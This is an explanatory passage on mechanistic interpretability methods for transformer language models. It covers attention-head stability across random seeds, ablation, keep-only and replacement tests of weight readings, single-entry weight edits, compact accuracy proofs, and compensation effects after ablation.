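In language models, a head with the expected weights may be in a different place. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models, most of them from 50 random starts per architecture. They matched each head in one model to the head in the same layer of another with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have a positive cosine, and choosing the best match raises it further. Heads with a similarity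 of 0.70 could therefore still differ considerably.

When Bali and colleagues allowed heads to match across layers, similarity rose slightly, and heads in the middle layers often had their best match in a neighboring layer. Training with weight decay made heads in the deeper models more alike across random starts, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. So two groups using the same data and architecture could find different heads, and the use of weight decay, a routine training choice, affects how different those heads are.

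*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found a similar pattern for heads that attend to the previous token in the Pythia models. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every seed, but their positions varied considerably. If a researcher reads the weights of the head with the same number in a second model and finds nothing, the next step is to search the other layers and include the same search in the null comparison.

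## Testing a reading by changing the weights

A weight matrix can resemble a task's structure without affecting the model's answers. To find out whether the model uses the structure, a researcher can change the weights and check whether the answers change as the reading predicts. The researcher can remove the structured part, keep only that part, replace the weights with the ideal matrix, or edit a single entry. Each of these tests requires a more exact reading than the one before.

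### Removing, keeping and replacing

In the four-node chain from the section on scoring, node 3 has one edge, to node 4, and the trained scores for query 3 are (1, 0, 3, 4).

| Weights | Scores for query 3 | Attention on node 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | (1, 0, 3, 4) | 70% |
| Edge removed | (1, 0, 3, 1.33) | 14% |
| Only the edge kept | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 4) | 83% |
| Template, at the fitted scale | (0, 0, 0, 3.1) | 88% |

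Removing the edge here means lowering its score to the average of the other three. Keeping only the edge means replacing each of the other three scores with their average.

Removing a supposedly important part refutes the reading if the model still does the task equally well and no other component has taken over. A drop in performance only weakly supports the reading, because removing any large part of a matrix may hurt performance, so the researcher should also remove random parts of the same size for comparison. Removal can also confirm that a part is unimportant. When Gross and colleagues deleted the position-dependent scores from their 151 models that name the largest of four numbers, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

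If the model performs far worse when only the structured part of the weights remains, the reading omits something the model needs. Good performance shows that the kept part can do the task, but the full model may do it another way. For example, Drori's pronoun circuit worked without the query and key weights that the full model uses.

Replacement tests the exact values as well as their location. A reading fails this test if the answers change, even if they improve. In the table, the template puts more attention on node 4 than the trained weights do, so a model using the template might outperform the trained one.

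### Editing one entry

The most specific test is to change one entry in a weight matrix and predict which answer will change. Neither of the two path-finding studies ran this test, but their simplified model can illustrate it. For current node i and target j, the model scores each possible next node k as M_ki + V_kj. After one training step on the five-node graph (edges 1→2, 1→5, 2→3 and 3→4), the model at node 1 with target 4 wrongly scores node 4 highest, and column 4 of V doesn't reflect that node 2 leads to node 4.

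Suppose we raise the entry for node 2 in that column from −0.6 to 0.9.

| Current node | Target | Scores before | Scores after | Chosen node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1.5, 0, 1, 0) | 4, then 2 |
| 2 | 4 | (−1, −1, 2, 1, −1) | (−1, 0.5, 2, 1, −1) | 3 both times |
| 3 | 4 | (−1, −1, 0, 3, −1) | (−1, 0.5, 0, 3, −1) | 4 both times |
| 1 | 2 | (−0.6, 1.4, −0.6, −0.6, 0.4) | unchanged | 2 both times |

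The edited model writes the correct path 1→2→3→4, which was not in the training data. The reading also predicts that the model will switch to node 2 once node 2's entry has risen by more than 1, the original gap between its entry and node 4's.

An edit can also produce a particular mistake. Lowering the entry for node 3 from 0.4 to −1.1 in the original weights should make the model jump from node 2 straight to node 4. The other choices in the table should stay the same.

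The reading is wrong if the predicted choice doesn't change, or if it changes at a very different value. It is also wrong if the model starts choosing node 2 for every target, because then the entry would not be specific to target 4.

In an ordinary transformer, an entry of the value-output matrix isn't a separate weight. Adding δabᵀ to W_OW_V, where a and b are vectors and δ is a number, changes the table by

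δ (Ua)(Eᵀb)ᵀ

An edit changes a single entry only if Ua is zero except at the chosen output and Eᵀb is zero except at the chosen source. This is generally impossible with 500 nodes and 120 dimensions, so the edit will also change other entries, and the researcher has to predict those effects as well.

### A task that two added tables can't do

This kind of edit assumes that the model adds its tables. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, studied a path-finding task for which adding isn't enough. Besides correct paths, their training data included paths that end with a step along a nonexistent edge, followed by an abort token. On the invalid paths, the loss covered only the abort token, so the models learned to flag invalid steps without learning to make them.

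Suppose a model scored each step as f(previous node) + g(current node). In the five-node graph, 1→2 and 3→4 are edges, but 1→4 and 3→2 are not. Yet

[f(1) + g(2)] + [f(3) + g(4)] = [f(1) + g(4)] + [f(3) + g(2)]

If each pair of nodes is scored by adding a value from one table for the previous node to a value from another table for the current node, the two edges have the same total score as the two non-edges. No threshold can then put both edges on one side and both non-edges on the other, so adding the two tables cannot capture the rule.

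Feng and colleagues also fitted three free tables, for the previous node, the current node and the target, to the training labels from a 300-node graph. After an invalid step, the fitted tables gave the abort token an average probability of 56.6%, compared with 99.99% for the trained transformer. After a valid step, they gave it about 8%, compared with 0.01% for the transformer.

A hand-built transformer solves the problem with its feed-forward layer. One head fetches the previous node's row of the adjacency matrix. For each node v, a feed-forward unit then computes

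max(0, [current node is v] + [previous node has an edge to v] − 1)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The result is 1 only when both are true, and it cancels a constant signal to abort. The trained models do the reverse: a small group of units responds strongly after invalid steps and raises the abort score. Comparing their weights with the hand-built ones would give the wrong sign.

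Feng and colleagues tested whether the models use the previous node by changing the attention or the inputs rather than the weights. They averaged the results over six 300-node graphs, each with its own model. The "main head" is the one that attends more to the previous node after an invalid step.

| Change after an invalid step | Probability of aborting |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.987 |
| No attention to the previous node, main head | 0.089 |
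| No attention to the previous node, other head | 0.861 |
| No attention to the previous node, both heads | 0.008 |
| No attention to the target, both heads | 0.911 |
| No attention to the current node, both heads | 0.997 |
| Previous node swapped to make the step valid | 0.001 |
| Feed-forward output removed | 0.000 |

The swap is the most informative test because it leaves the model intact and tests a prediction of a particular answer. It also reduced the feed-forward layer's contribution to the abort score from 29.6 to 1.5, while everything before that layer contributed about −1 both before and after the swap. Removing the whole feed-forward output is weaker evidence because it could disrupt almost any behavior.

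The table covers only cases where the target can still be reached from the current node, about 18% of the total. In the other cases, the models still aborted with an average probability of 0.72 after the swap, because no valid path to the target remained. Averaging over all cases would have made the previous node look much less important.

The study also found that, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, value-column entries were higher on average for reachable but unobserved pairs than for unreachable pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues had found almost no difference. The study's averages also come from uncentered entries, so differences between nodes may account for some of the gap.

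### Keeping 9% of the directions in GPT-2

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied the keep-only test to GPT-2 small. They split each head's query-key and value-output products, and the feed-forward matrices, into singular directions, and gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1. They then froze the model's weights and trained the masks to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original.

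| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the recipient in two-person sentences | 8.7% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Choosing a larger number | 4.8% | not reported | not reported | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 75% | 77% | 86% |

About 9% of the directions were therefore enough to retain most of the accuracy on the two-person sentences. For the number task, 5% seems to have been too few, since exact match was only 33%. The chosen directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values did, which fits Franco and colleagues' finding that a head may rely on small singular values.

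The 9% is closer to the share of directions that must carry information from the actual prompt than to the share of weights the model needs to run. In the value-output and feed-forward matrices, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations along the switched-off directions with those from a similar prompt with a different answer, to keep the inputs to later layers within their usual range. In the query-key matrices, they removed the switched-off directions.

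This test is also easy to pass because the masks were trained for each task. Drori's similar search found circuits for behavior that the model had no reason to learn. Running the mask search on such a behavior would show how much the search can produce on its own. Changing the strength of particular directions gives better evidence, and in the pronoun task it reversed the model's choice every time. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out each direction's effect on the model as a whole.

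### Turning a reading into a guarantee

Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs is the strongest case so far. In their proofs, they assume the worst about anything the reading doesn't explain, whereas a mask search selects the most favorable parts to keep.

As the first section described, one main pattern in the score matrix makes the head attend mostly to the largest number, and the value-output matrix copies that number. The direct path from the last token to the output has little effect.

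Testing all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, would give the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that a head adds a weighted average of value columns:

1. Choose the largest number, the last number and one other, smaller number. Choose how many positions the smaller number fills, and let the largest fill the rest.
2. Check that the largest number wins even if position affects the scores in the worst possible way.
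3. If several smaller numbers pass this check separately, the model is also right on sequences that mix them, because the head's output is then an average of outputs that all give the right answer.

Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and two of the other three positions hold numbers below 50. If 48 of the 50 smaller numbers pass, the proof counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500 possible sequences as correct. It counts all the others as errors, including any the model gets right, so the result is a lower bound on accuracy.

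A proof can be shorter still if it uses more of the reading. A number far enough below the largest gets little attention, so its exact value column hardly matters. The proof can therefore treat all such numbers as one case and assume the worst value column among them. It can also replace the score matrix with its main pattern and bound the error this introduces.

| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
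| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Treats sufficiently small numbers as one case | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also reduces the scores to their main pattern | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Also avoids multiplying out the attention matrices | 31.6% | 2 million |

Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. The 67.5% proof is better evidence for the reading than the 95.3% proof, despite its lower bound, because it also relies on the claim that one pattern explains the scores. The 95.3% proof needs only the division into separate tables and the averaging argument.

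Among the 151 models, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the main pattern was more dominant. A bound can therefore be used to evaluate a reading. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation by its accuracy and simplicity.

The same method works for longer sequences. Checking combinations of three numbers guarantees 94.1% accuracy for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, each in under two minutes. Testing every sequence of twenty would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

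### Noise that might add up

The bounds drop because small unexplained parts could, in principle, combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each of the four matrices whose product is the score matrix, then tried to limit what the leftovers could do together. For one model, they obtained these limits on the largest difference within a row:

| Method | Largest difference |
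| --- | --- |
| Multiply out the leftovers and measure | 1.85 |
| Use the largest singular value of their product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 |
| Multiply the four matrices' overall sizes | 2,732 |

Each step of one number on this scale raises the score by about 7. The actual error is about a quarter of a step, but multiplying the singular values only limits it to about six steps. This method assumes that the four leftovers combine to produce the largest possible error, which they don't. A better method gives a limit of 5.7 but still multiplies some of the matrices together. A version that avoids multiplying them gives a limit of 97, and the 31.6% proof has to use a version like this.

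A loose bound doesn't refute a reading, because the model may behave as described even though nobody has found a short proof that the errors stay small. Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid multiplying out the value-output matrix. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the matrix copies 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs, which previously had to be written by hand for each task. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but a single set of features describes the activations in many layers. The proof passes an error limit from layer to layer:

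new limit = (largest stretch by the layer) × (old limit) + (error added by the layer)

If each layer can triple the error it receives and adds 0.1 of its own, the upper bound on the error is 0.1 after the first layer, then 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after the next three. On a language model with 33 million parameters, this method gave useful bounds for single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from interactions between features that act on the same neuron. When the crosscoder was trained with a penalty on these interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of a feed-forward layer's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

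Other guarantees are narrower. The method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) can certify that the most-attended tokens stay the same when an input changes within set limits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and methods that verify circuits still work only on small models.

### Compensation by other components

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 for every unit the head adds. Together they add 3. If we remove the head, the neuron also stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The neuron follows the same rule before and after the removal, but its contribution rises from −2 to 0, which can look like compensation for the missing head.

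*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that such counterweights explain much of what researchers call self-repair. Its experiments varied the signal from one or two key neurons in four language models that judge statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and singular directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads tested on the two-person sentences also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

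Other heads can compensate more as a researcher removes more heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same backup response, so some of that response must depend on indirect paths.

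If removing a head has no effect, the researcher should look for backup heads before rejecting the reading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing the main heads and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. In 11 of 12 held-out cases, this measure correlated positively with how much each head helped the model recover.

### Removal that strengthens the signal

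Setting a value to zero doesn't necessarily remove the information it carries. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for true statements and 6 for false ones, each one unit from the neutral value of 5. Setting the activation to zero puts it five units from neutral, on the "true" side. This makes the signal five times as strong for both kinds of statement and reverses it for false ones.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows that setting a neuron to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another prompt, also changes the signal by an amount that depends on the data. The response was proportional to the change only within the range of normal activations. It leveled off beyond a complete reversal of the signal, so a large artificial change is a poor guide to normal behavior.

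The same problem affects weights, because deleting part of a value-output matrix sets that part's contribution to zero, which may be far from its usual value. Replacing the contribution with its average is a fairer test, and a researcher can also check that the activations entering later layers stay within their normal range.

### Simplified models on new inputs

A replacement that reproduces nearly every answer may still work only on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had 32 dimensions and one head per layer. The second-layer head attended to the most recent unmatched bracket.

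Friedman and colleagues simplified this head by projecting its keys and queries onto their main singular vectors, computed from 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions left, the model gave the same answers as the original on nearly 100% of tests whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Grouping the keys and queries into clusters had the same effect. Someone who studied only the simplified head would therefore have underestimated how well the original model handles new arrangements.

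Another simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring key, as an ideal bracket-matching head would. The simplified model matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly better, so someone studying the simplified model would have overestimated the original.

Larger models trained on Java code also became harder to imitate when tested on other programming languages. The gap between a model and its simplification varied with the kind of prediction, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that it may be widest where the model has to use a particular feature precisely, as in matching brackets. A replacement test should therefore include inputs unlike those used to build the simplification, especially inputs on which the proposed rule and a shortcut would give different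 answers.
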